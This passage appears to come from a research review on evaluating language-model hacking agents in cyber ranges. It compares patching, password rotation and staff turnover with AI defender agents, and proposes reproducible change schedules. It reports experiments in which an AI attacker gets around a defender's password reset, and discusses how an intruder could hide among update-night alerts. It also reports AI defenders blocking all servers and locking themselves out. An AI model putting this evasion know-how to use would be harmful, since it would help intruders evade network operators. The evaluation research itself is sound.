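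The training examples came from outside these benchmarks, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Whether it would carry over to intrusion is unknown. If it did, two models that both finish 60% of their attempts on a frozen range could perform differently in a working network. Over 14 days, one that recovers from 10% of breaks would finish about 31% of its attempts, and one that recovers from 90% would finish about 57%.

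## Ordinary change compared with an active defender

An agent that copes well when a password expires may still fail against somebody who changes the password to keep the agent out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the missing element in cyber ranges is an opponent. If they are right, evaluators may be able to ignore patching and staff turnover once they have added a defender.

The experiments compare the same ranges with and without defending agents, which watch the logs, tighten settings, block traffic and replace passwords during the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended test. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

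Without defenders, the attacker's success rate ranged from 41% to 100%. The lowest figure comes from MHBench, where the attacker captured 67 of 164 flags (markers hidden on target machines) across eight networks. With defenders, the paper reports a range of 0% to 55%, but several of its results are above 55%.

### One defender or many

The researchers placed defenders on two MHBench networks in three ways: one defender on a single machine that the attacker might have to pass through, a separate defender on every machine, or one defender with administrator access to the whole network. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured in each 60-minute session. Results for the two defender models differed in only one case, by one flag.

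| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender with access to all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper describes a fall from 100% to 0% on both networks, but without a defender the attacker captured only 67% of the flags on the larger one. A defender on a single machine made little difference on that network because the attacker could choose among ten web servers with the same flaw.

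The defenders that stopped the attack completely finished their first round of work in 3 to 15 minutes, whereas organisations take a median of 9 days to close a flaw that attackers are known to use, according to Abbasi's figures. The defenders were this fast because they changed settings instead of installing updates. They restricted remote logins, removed risky permissions and set firewalls to refuse traffic by default. On the larger network, these changes made every server unreachable, which would keep out staff and customers as well as attackers. The experiment didn't measure this loss of service because it counted only flags.

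### Changing the passwords

The researchers also used two exercises from CYBER RANGES and counted the machines that the attacker fully controlled. In one, which imitates a technology company, the attacker needed 4 hours 11 minutes without a defender to take over 11 of the 13 machines it found. It used default and reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, and exploited no software flaws, so a round of updates would probably not have stopped it.

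With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took 6 machines in 12 hours 9 minutes. The paper reports this as a threefold slowdown and a 45% drop in compromised machines. The 55% in its overall range is apparently 6 out of 11. Both comparisons use the more successful of the attacker's two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker also took only 6 machines, because some workstations crashed. The threefold slowdown compares the lengths of whole sessions, but the attacker facing Opus 4.6 had copied the password data for every account on the company's central system after about four and a half hours.

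Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the defender changing all the passwords on that central system. But the defender left the factory passwords on the monitoring software, which had recorded the commands used to set the new passwords. The attacker logged in to that software and read a new administrator password. The attacker, a language-model agent, therefore recovered from a password change, but it needed the defender's mistake to do so.

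When alias2-mini defended the same network, it changed no passwords. It detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. Four hours in, it locked itself out by disabling password logins on its own machine without setting up another way to connect. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes, almost the same result as with no defender.

Ordinary change also commonly includes password changes, but at the rate given earlier of one change every 90 days, a particular password has only about a 0.6% chance of changing during a 12-hour attack. The defender changed all the passwords during the exercise.

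### A defender with a head start

The second exercise imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. Without a defender, the attacker captured 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions. It captured none against either defender, but those runs lasted only 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes. The fair comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker captured 3 machines in 4 hours 10 minutes.

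Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. In a separate run, alias2-mini never detected the attacker. It put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, but the attacker still made no progress. The paper attributes the attacker's failure mostly to strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which were in place before either agent started. Evaluators can build such protections into the snapshot of a frozen range without adding a defender.

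The same is true of some of Opus 4.6's work. In both exercises, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. In this one, Opus 4.6 used the time to add 17 firewall rules and remove old malware. A snapshot taken after those 30 minutes would have included those changes, and a frozen range built from it would have been harder to attack. The experiment doesn't show how much the defender's later reactions to the attacker helped.

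Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each exercise only once per defender, and they acknowledge that defences vary enough between runs to require repeated tests. The attacker set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy, so they think their results probably overstate how well defenders detect intruders. They declare no competing interests, although they test Alias Robotics's agent software on exercises supplied by CYBER RANGES. No test included ordinary change without a defender, so the results can't separate the effect of ordinary change from that of a defender.

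### Patching as maintenance and as defence

A patch can belong to either category. The laboratory-equipment company's monthly updates are ordinary change, but an update that the IT team installs to block a suspected intruder is a defender action. Hurrying to fix a flaw because CISA has listed it is a response to attackers elsewhere, but it is still ordinary change, because the team would do it whether or not it suspected an intruder in its own network.

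*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than RangeFactory, simulates a defender who has to choose which flaws to patch on a limited budget. The simulated network has office computers, a public web server and industrial equipment, and the attacks are modelled on those of a hacking group called APT3. The paper compares five patching rules, four with fixed criteria and a fifth, also called CyGATE, that changes its priorities as the attack develops. The table shows averages from 100 simulations of each rule, with the cost of patching subtracted in the fourth column.

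| What the rule puts first | Value protected | Cost of patching | Value minus cost | Simulations with no compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the flaw | $168,870 | $3,722 | $165,148 | 7% |
| Severity and likelihood of attack | $166,640 | $6,815 | $159,825 | 6% |
| Value of the machine | $172,390 | $3,885 | $168,505 | 11% |
| Risk removed for the money | $171,340 | $5,671 | $165,669 | 7% |
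| Adjusts during the attack (CyGATE) | $175,510 | $7,266 | $168,244 | 21% |

CyGATE protected the most value and most often prevented any compromise, but it spent the most. After costs, it finished $261 behind the rule that patches the most valuable machines first. Its lead of 21 to 11 in simulations without a compromise could be luck, since chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. In these simulations, patching by that fixed rule did about as well as patching that reacted to the intruder. Both results depend on modelled costs and success rates, so they are weak evidence about real networks.

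The paper describes two kinds of attacker. One follows a fixed five-step script, like a replay of a recorded attack. The other adapts by treating a failed attempt as evidence that somebody has patched the flaw and trying something else after repeated failures. Jiang, Oo and colleagues publish one ranking of the five rules and don't compare rankings for the two attackers, but the order could plausibly differ between them.

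Suppose 8 of 10 recorded attacks began with a flaw in the web server, and 6 of the 10 later used a flaw in the payroll server. If the attacks are replayed exactly as recorded, patching the web server stops 8 of them and patching the payroll server stops 6. But suppose an intruder blocked at the web server has a 90% chance of finding another way in, while one blocked at the payroll server has only a 30% chance of getting around the patch. Patching the web server then stops about 1 attack, and patching the payroll server stops about 4.

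Similarly, on the 6-machine MHBench network, a single defender secured the main web server within five minutes. The attacker used a second web server with the same flaw and still captured 4 of the 6 flags.

To measure the effect of patches, evaluators need to let the agent respond to them, whether they are scheduled updates or a defender's emergency fixes. If evaluators instead took the logs from a frozen range and crossed out the steps that an update would have blocked, they would count every blocked step as a failure, even where the agent would have found another route.

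### How ordinary change hides an intruder

Ordinary change can also make an intruder harder for a defender to notice. In a range with no staff and no maintenance, almost every login, new account and altered setting is the agent's work. At the laboratory-equipment company, a new account might belong to the bookkeeper's successor, a newly opened port might be for the scanner repair, and thousands of files change at once on update night.

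Nyberg and colleagues measured part of this effect by running their network without an attacker. Every 30 seconds, their software checked the logs for signs of particular attack steps. On average, the check for each step produced a false alert 1.7% of the time without simulated staff and 3.3% of the time with them, or about 4 and 8 times in a two-hour episode. Even without simulated staff, Windows security software and the mail server generated some log events.

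False alerts matter more when a defender acts on them. The researchers added the cost of the attack to a cost for every machine the defender switched off or disconnected from the network. The table shows the average total cost when the attacker kept to the fastest route.

| Defender | Without staff | With staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 |
| Simple program that reacts to every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 |
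| Program trained without false alarms | 6,307 | 13,205 |
| Program trained with false alarms | 3,214 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | not tested | 2,956 |

Every automated defender resulted in a higher cost than no defender. The presence of staff made this much worse, mainly because the programs shut down or blocked machines in response to harmless activity. The three human operators avoided most of these mistakes but still did no better than no defender. Defence was more worthwhile against the attacker that explored the network: with staff present, two other operators reduced the cost from 10,875 to 2,875.

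Staff can also undo a defender's work. In an early version of the experiment, simulated employees kept turning machines back on after a defender shut them down, until the researchers disabled that behaviour.

The simulated staff only did routine work, so these results don't measure false alerts caused by patching, configuration drift or staff turnover. Such changes could add alerts, and updates would add them in bursts. Suppose the company's IT team can check 20 alerts a day and an intruder causes 4. If nothing else sets off alerts, the team checks all 4. If routine activity causes another 80 and the team chooses at random, it has about a 67% chance of checking at least one of the intruder's. If an update night raises the number of routine alerts from 80 to 800, the chance falls to about 10%. An intruder could hide its activity among the updates, though an update might also close the flaw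 it needs.

Turnover can also make an intruder easier to spot. After the IT team disables a former bookkeeper's account, nobody has a good reason to use it, so an attempt to log in with her old password is more suspicious than it was when she worked there.

Adding a defender to an otherwise static range may therefore replace one error with another. Without ordinary activity to mask its actions, the agent may be too easy to detect, and so appear less capable than it would be in a working network.

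### Which stops an intruder first

A competent defender affects a short attack far more than ordinary change does. On MHBench, defenders covering the whole network reduced the attacker's score to zero within an hour. At the rates estimated earlier, ordinary change has a 0.2% chance of breaking a single attack path in an hour and about a 3% chance in 12 hours.

Over two weeks, an intruder is about as likely to lose a single path to ordinary change as to be detected. Ordinary change has a 54% chance of breaking the path in that time, and half of Mandiant's 2025 cases were discovered within 14 days. A spy who goes unnoticed for months and depends on one path will probably lose it to ordinary change before being detected.

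The relative chances of discovery and routine change also affect what an agent should conclude when a password stops working. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a defender has noticed a noisy intruder within two and a half days and revoked the password. The chance of a routine change in that time is about 3%, so a failed login means discovery roughly 88% of the time. For a quiet intruder after 14 days, the chance of discovery might be 5% and the chance of a routine change is about 14%, so a failed login means discovery only about 26% of the time.

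When a password changes, a noisy intruder should probably hide or leave, while a quiet one may do better to look for another password. In a range where only a defender changes passwords, an agent can safely assume that any change means it has been discovered, so the test doesn't show whether the agent can tell a defender's response from a routine change.

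## Building change into a range while keeping results comparable

To test whether an agent can tell routine maintenance from a response to its discovery, an evaluator needs a range where passwords also change for ordinary reasons. The evaluator must also put every agent through the same changes to compare them fairly. Changes in a working network are unpredictable, but in a range they only have to be unpredictable to the agent, so the evaluator can draw up a random list once, save it and carry it out in every run.

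Most of the parts needed to build a range that changes while keeping results comparable exist, but no published range seems to combine them to test language-model agents. Many tools advertised as making a network "dynamic" only generate activity, such as simulated emails and web browsing, while the network itself stays the same. This activity doesn't change users' passwords, so an agent can keep using one it has stolen.

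### Copying patches and drift from a real network

The most direct method is to record a real network's changes and repeat them in the copy. Crussell and colleagues proposed this as future work. Their software stores a network as a graph in which each machine has a list of properties, such as its address and the services it runs. They would record the same network on two days and build a copy from the first day's graph. The software would then compare the two days' graphs and send the running copy the commands to make it match the second.

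This method would actually change the copy, but only in ways the recordings show. Scans and captured traffic show the machines present, their open ports and sometimes their software versions, but they don't normally list everyone's accounts and permissions. The method could therefore reproduce a new server or a forgotten firewall port, but would probably miss the bookkeeper's resignation. Crussell and colleagues' copy of the SCinet conference network also used generic containers in place of the devices' own systems, so it had none of the original software to patch.

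Recording errors would also look like changes. If each day's recording misses a random 5% of 1,000 machines, about 48 machines will seem to leave the network from one day to the next and another 48 will seem to join it, even if nothing has changed. An agent with a foothold on a machine that seemed to leave would lose it because of a measurement error. Some gaps are likely, since the software discards devices whose records are inconsistent.

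No published range appears to copy changes continuously from a live network. Stout, Urias and colleagues at Sandia had already complained in *Dynamic Cybersecurity Training Environments for an Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2017) that training ranges are often "stuck in the contexts they were developed in" and take too much work to maintain. Their own range let trainers change the network itself by adding machines and users. It also included artificial traffic and replayed user sessions, which only add activity.

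### Simulated staff who never resign

Simulated users have become quite realistic, but most represent office workers with permanent jobs. *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues, 2021) describes software that operates a computer from outside, as a person would, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It can write emails, browse the web and edit documents. It also makes small random mouse movements while simulating reading, because some malware checks for a human before it acts.

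The accounts stay the same throughout. In principle, the same software could act as the IT technician, open the account-management program and disable the bookkeeper's account. Dey and colleagues list administrative tasks among the actions they still need to add. For a repeatable test, a short script that disables the account would be more reliable than software that has to find the right button on the screen.

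*ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a European platform for linking cyber ranges, with a user simulator that follows a timetable. Before an exercise, organisers set the number of users, their roles and the time of each action. Some users respond to phishing emails, some attack the network, and others browse or create files. None of the listed actions adds or removes an account. Trainers can also alter the timetable during an exercise. This helps with teaching, but it would spoil a comparison between two models unless the evaluators saved the altered timetable and used it for both.

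The synthetic insider-threat data from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division includes staff turnover. It contains artificial records of an imaginary company's logins, emails, web visits and file use, along with monthly lists of its employees. When someone leaves, their name disappears from the next list. But the dataset includes no working machines, so an agent can't test whether a former employee's password still works. Range builders could use similar monthly lists and write a script that creates and disables real accounts to match them.

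### New services during an exercise

Competitions for defenders have long included real service changes. In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams run a small organisation's network while professionals attack it. The organisers also assign business tasks, called injects, which may require a team to add accounts or set up a new service.

Accounts, software and settings actually change as a result, but each team decides how to do the work and may do it late or badly, so networks that start the day identical differ within hours. That is acceptable in a competition that judges the teams' work, but in a test of attacking agents it would give different agents different targets. A script can carry out the same task in the same way every time. The ACTING platform's language for describing exercises already allows timed and conditional triggers.

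### Change in simulators

Simulators, which represent a network as data without running its machines, make change much easier to add, but few researchers have added it. *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies 65 studies and tools. In 43, the network never changed. In 20, it changed only because of the attacker or a defender. In the remaining two, it also changed for other reasons.

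The count depends on what one includes. Wang and colleagues also describe CALDERA, a 2016 system with a simulated defender that is unaware of the attacker and only restarts machines and logs in at random. They don't count it among the two, although a random restart is a good example of ordinary change.

One of the two studies added background users to networks of 11 to 21 machines, but these users opened only one set of connections each round, so the network hardly changed. The other, *DynPen* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), trained an attack program in a simulation where the properties of the machines and the connections between them change. *DynPen* reports that the program learned much faster when it kept track of the changes it observed. But Wang and colleagues point out that the experiments used only ten machines and didn't quantify the changes, so it is hard to say how much change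 the program could handle.

Wang and colleagues' generator, AutoPT-Sim, produces networks of 10, 100 or 1,000 machines as a series of snapshots over time. Each machine can have an operating system, software versions, saved passwords and known flaws, and the user sets what proportion of the network changes between snapshots. Accounts and software versions therefore change, but only as entries in a dataset. A single proportion is also too crude to represent an office well, because people change passwords far more often than operating systems.

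### Drawing a schedule and replaying it

A range of real machines can combine scripted changes with the control that simulators offer. Suppose evaluators build a miniature version of the laboratory-equipment company, with ten machines and ten employees. The agent starts on a sales laptop and has to reach the payroll database. The builders give it two routes:

- The file server has a flaw that lets the agent read a file containing the bookkeeper's password. Her account opens the payroll server through a firewall port.
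- The warehouse computer has a technician's saved password, which opens the backup server. That server holds a copy of the payroll database.

The procedure could then be as follows.

1. List everything that can change and give each item a daily rate.
2. Draw a time for each change with a random-number generator. Record its seed, the starting value that makes it produce the same numbers again.
3. Add the consequences of each change and put them in a workable order.
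4. Carry out the schedule on a spare copy of the range without an agent. After each event, run a scripted attack to check whether a route to the goal remains.
5. Save the schedule together with every update file it needs.
6. For each run, restore the snapshot, start the agent, apply the events at their set times and log the state of the network after each one.
7. Put every model through the same schedules.

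If each machine has one important flaw and one important setting, and each employee has one account with one password, 40 things can change. The earlier estimates give daily rates of 0.0375 for a flaw, 1/90 for a password, 1/180 for a setting and 0.001 for an employee's departure or change of role.

For each item, the generator draws a number *u* between 0 and 1. If the item changes at rate *r*, the time until it changes, in days, is

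−ln(*u*)/*r*.

For the file server's flaw, a draw of 0.95 gives 1.37 days, or about 33 hours. A draw of 0.5 would give 18.5 days, so the update would not arrive during a three-day run.

This formula can schedule events at unrealistic times, such as a resignation at 04:00. The evaluators therefore need a fixed rule that moves updates to the following night, departures to the end of the working day and other changes into office hours. The table shows a possible schedule for a run from 09:00 on Monday to 09:00 on Thursday.

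| Simulated time | Event | Origin | Effect on the agent's routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | Technician closes an unused port on the mail server | Drawn | None |
| Wednesday 02:00 | File server installs an update and restarts | Drawn | Removes the flaw that exposes the bookkeeper's password |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Sales manager changes her password | Drawn | None |
| Wednesday 17:00 | Bookkeeper leaves and the IT team disables her account | Drawn | Closes the route through her account |
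| Wednesday 17:10 | IT team creates her successor's account | Follows from her departure | None yet |
| Wednesday 17:20 | Successor receives the finance manager's permissions | Follows from the new account | Gives the agent another account worth stealing |

An agent that copies the bookkeeper's password on Tuesday can use it until 17:00 on Wednesday. If an agent doesn't reach the file server until Wednesday morning, it must instead find the route through the backup server.

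The successor can't receive permissions before the account exists. Meta's Agents Research Environments, the platform that runs the Gaia2 phone errands, enforces this kind of ordering by storing events in a graph, where each event happens only after all its prerequisites have finished (*ARE*, 2025). Evaluators also need a rule for events that the agent has made impossible. For example, if the agent has deleted the bookkeeper's account, the range could skip an event that needs that account and record the reason.

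The check on the spare copy should be an actual attack, because a route that looks open on a diagram may not work. RangeFactory found this problem in many of its networks.

Evaluators should keep schedules that close every route, because real maintenance sometimes shuts an intruder out completely and a score that leaves out those cases will be too high. They can report these schedules separately. Suppose 10% of schedules eventually close every route. An agent reaches the goal in 50% of its runs on the other schedules and in 20% of its runs on these, where it sometimes succeeds before the last route closes. Its overall score is then 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%, or 47%.

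The log saves reviewers a lot of work after the run. If an agent stops making progress at 17:05 on Wednesday, they can see from the log that the bookkeeper's account had just closed and that the backup route was still open. They can then check whether the agent searched for that route.

### How repeatable a schedule is

Saving the full schedule is safer than saving only the seed, because a later version of the software might produce different numbers from the same seed. The range also needs local copies of the update files. If the file server downloads whatever the vendor offers that day, a model tested in March will face a different server from one tested in January.

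Replaying a schedule repeats the planned changes, but two runs on real machines will still differ in small ways because operating systems restart at slightly different speeds and run background tasks. Runs on a frozen range made of real machines also differ for this reason. *ARE* reports that its environments always run the same way from the same starting state and seed, which is possible because everything in them is simulated.

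Evaluators should use many schedules of changes, because a single one might suit a particular model. With 95 schedules, they can run each model once on each schedule, so that every model faces the same changes and the results don't depend on any one schedule. It also makes sense to keep the schedules private so that developers can't train on them.

### Most schedules miss the attack path

The schedule in the table is unusually busy. At these rates, a three-day schedule has an average of 1.7 drawn events, and about 19% of schedules have none. The route through the bookkeeper's account breaks in only about 15% of schedules, so most runs would give no evidence of how an agent copes with change.

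A conditional event can fix this. For example, the range could disable the bookkeeper's account 20 minutes after the agent first logs in with it. Every agent that gets that far would then lose access to it at the same point in its plan, however fast it works. Unlike ordinary change, this event depends on what the agent does, and the agent might take the timing as a sign that it has been discovered. But it measures the share of breaks from which an agent recovers, which the earlier calculations lacked.

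Evaluators can then combine the share of interruptions an agent recovers from with the realistic rates. If an agent finishes 60% of its runs on the frozen range and recovers from half of its interruptions, it should finish about 55% of its runs over three days of ordinary change. This estimate assumes that agents recover equally well from a disabled account, a patch and a closed port, so evaluators would be wise to test all three.

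### Choosing a clock

Evaluators who schedule a change, such as the bookkeeper leaving at 17:00 on Wednesday, have to decide what advances the range's clock. The simplest choice is real time, in which three days in the range take three days in the laboratory. A slow agent then meets more changes than a fast one, as it would in a working network. But a fault on the model developer's servers also uses up time, and three-day runs are expensive.

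*ARE* stops the clock while the model generates a response, then moves it forward by the time the response took. Slow thinking still counts against the model, but time lost to a server that fails to answer does not.

Another option is to let time advance only when the agent acts, so the agent can think for as long as it likes without missing anything. *ARE* contrasts its own design with Vending-Bench, which takes this approach and has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business. New events there, such as customers' purchases, arrive together each simulated morning.

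Whether the clock runs while an agent thinks can reverse a ranking. On Gaia2's time scenarios, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting lost to Claude 4 Sonnet when thinking took time, but won by 34.4% to 26.7% when every action took a fixed one second.

Evaluators can also compress time, so that one real minute counts as ten simulated ones. This shortens the test but makes every agent seem slower than it is. The table shows the chance, at the rates used above, that ordinary change breaks the route through the bookkeeper's account before each of two agents finishes. The quick agent takes 200 actions of 30 seconds each, and the slow one takes 100 actions of 10 minutes each.

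| Clock | Quick agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Five simulated minutes per action | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Ten simulated minutes per real minute | 3.8% | 32% |

The slow agent faces ten times the quick agent's risk in real time, but half as much risk as the quick agent when each action takes a fixed five minutes. Compressing time barely affects the quick agent's prospects, but it gives the slow agent a problem it wouldn't have in a real attack of the same length.

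For most purposes, it is probably best to count the agent's thinking time as simulated time, as *ARE* does, and to fast-forward only when the agent decides to wait. In *ARE*, an agent can ask to wait for a set period or until the next notification. The simulation then jumps from event to event, so scenarios that would take hours finish in minutes. An agent acting as a patient intruder could wait three simulated days and check for new openings without tying up the range for three real days.

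Pausing and fast-forwarding time is harder with real machines. Sandia's minimega, the software that ran Crussell and colleagues' copy, can pause virtual machines while a model thinks. But if the agent has started a long port scan, the machines must keep running until it ends. Fast-forwarding to a later day also means running the nightly backups and ending the login sessions that would have expired by then. An agent shouldn't receive a notification about every change, and *ARE* lets its users choose which events produce one.

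### Ordinary change with and without a defender

An experiment could settle the disagreement between Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who think the missing element is an opponent, and those who think ordinary change matters in its own right. Evaluators would test the same agent on the same range under four conditions: a frozen network, ordinary change alone, a defender alone, and both together.

Several outcomes are plausible. If ordinary change lowers the agent's score when there is no defender but makes no difference when there is one, evaluators who add a defender don't need to simulate maintenance. If change raises the score when a defender is present, it is probably hiding the intruder among false alarms, and a range with a defender but no maintenance makes agents look too weak. If change makes no difference in either case, frozen ranges are as good as changing ones for testing attacks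 of that length.

The number of runs depends on the difference that evaluators want to detect. To distinguish success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% threshold, with a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. For 60% and 40%, that is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 runs per condition and 380 in all. The stricter Fisher test used earlier would need slightly over 100 per condition.

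Testing whether change has a different effect when a defender is present takes more runs. If the effects differ by 20 percentage points and the success rates in all four conditions (with and without change, each with and without a defender) are between 40% and 60%, each condition needs about 190 runs, or 760 in total.

At AISI's estimate of $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, 380 runs would cost about $32,000, not counting the defender's tokens. If each run took 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, running them on 20 copies of the range would take about 12 days. That is a lot for a pre-release test but affordable for a one-off experiment.

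A difference of 20 points won't appear in a short run, however. Over three days, ordinary change would lower a 60% success rate to about 51% at worst, and detecting that drop would take more than 450 runs per condition. The experiment should therefore cover at least a week of change. Evaluators could stop each agent partway through, apply a week's events, and let it resume with its notes. The pause uses no extra tokens and imitates an intruder who goes quiet and comes back later. In the conditions without ordinary change, evaluators would also move the clock forward a week but apply no routine events.

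If the agent still needs its whole route after the break and never recovers from a change, a one-week break would lower its score from 60% to about 41%. If it recovers half the time, its score would fall to about 50%, and detecting that drop would take about 385 runs per condition. Lengthening the break to 20 days would restore the 20-point drop.

The defender should be weak enough that the attacker's score can move in either direction. The defenders that covered a whole MHBench network left the attacker with no flags, so ordinary change couldn't have lowered its score. The defender should keep working during the week's gap, with the same time and token limits whether or not the network is changing. It must also learn about planned maintenance the way a real security team would, or it may treat every update as an attack.

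Researchers could run a cheap pilot in a simulator. DYNAS has separate settings for temporary service loss and intrusion detection, and Hassan and colleagues aimed for 100 completed attempts in each evaluation, about the number needed here. They argue that simulation allows many repeatable attempts and independent control of defences, while ranges of real machines reproduce an attack's execution more faithfully. A pilot with their attack programs could show which rates of change are worth testing, but not how a language model reacts to a refused password.

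### Testing on a live network

Evaluators can also get all four kinds of ordinary change without building anything, by testing on a network that people are using. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals, several existing AI agents and their own agent system, ARTEMIS, look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid findings.

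The university network was more realistic than any range because it had years of accumulated settings, real users and a real IT department. But nobody can restore it to a snapshot. If two participants work on different days, one may find a server that is switched off for the other. The university also has good reason to fix a serious flaw as soon as it learns of it, so later participants won't find that flaw. Repeating the test with a newer model would mean attacking a different network, and a higher score might reflect a better model or a less well maintained network.

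Failures on a live network are also hard to interpret. Nobody knows how many weaknesses there were to find, so nine valid findings can't be turned into a success rate. In the ten-machine range, the scripted attack shows whether a route was open at any given moment. The university network had no such check, so when an agent found nothing in one part of it, the agent may have missed something or there may have been nothing to find.

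Records from a live network could help make ranges more realistic. With the owner's permission, evaluators could spend a few months recording when machines receive updates, how long former employees' accounts stay open and which changes happen together. They could then use these records to schedule changes in the range, replacing assumed rates of change in passwords, settings and staff with measured ones.
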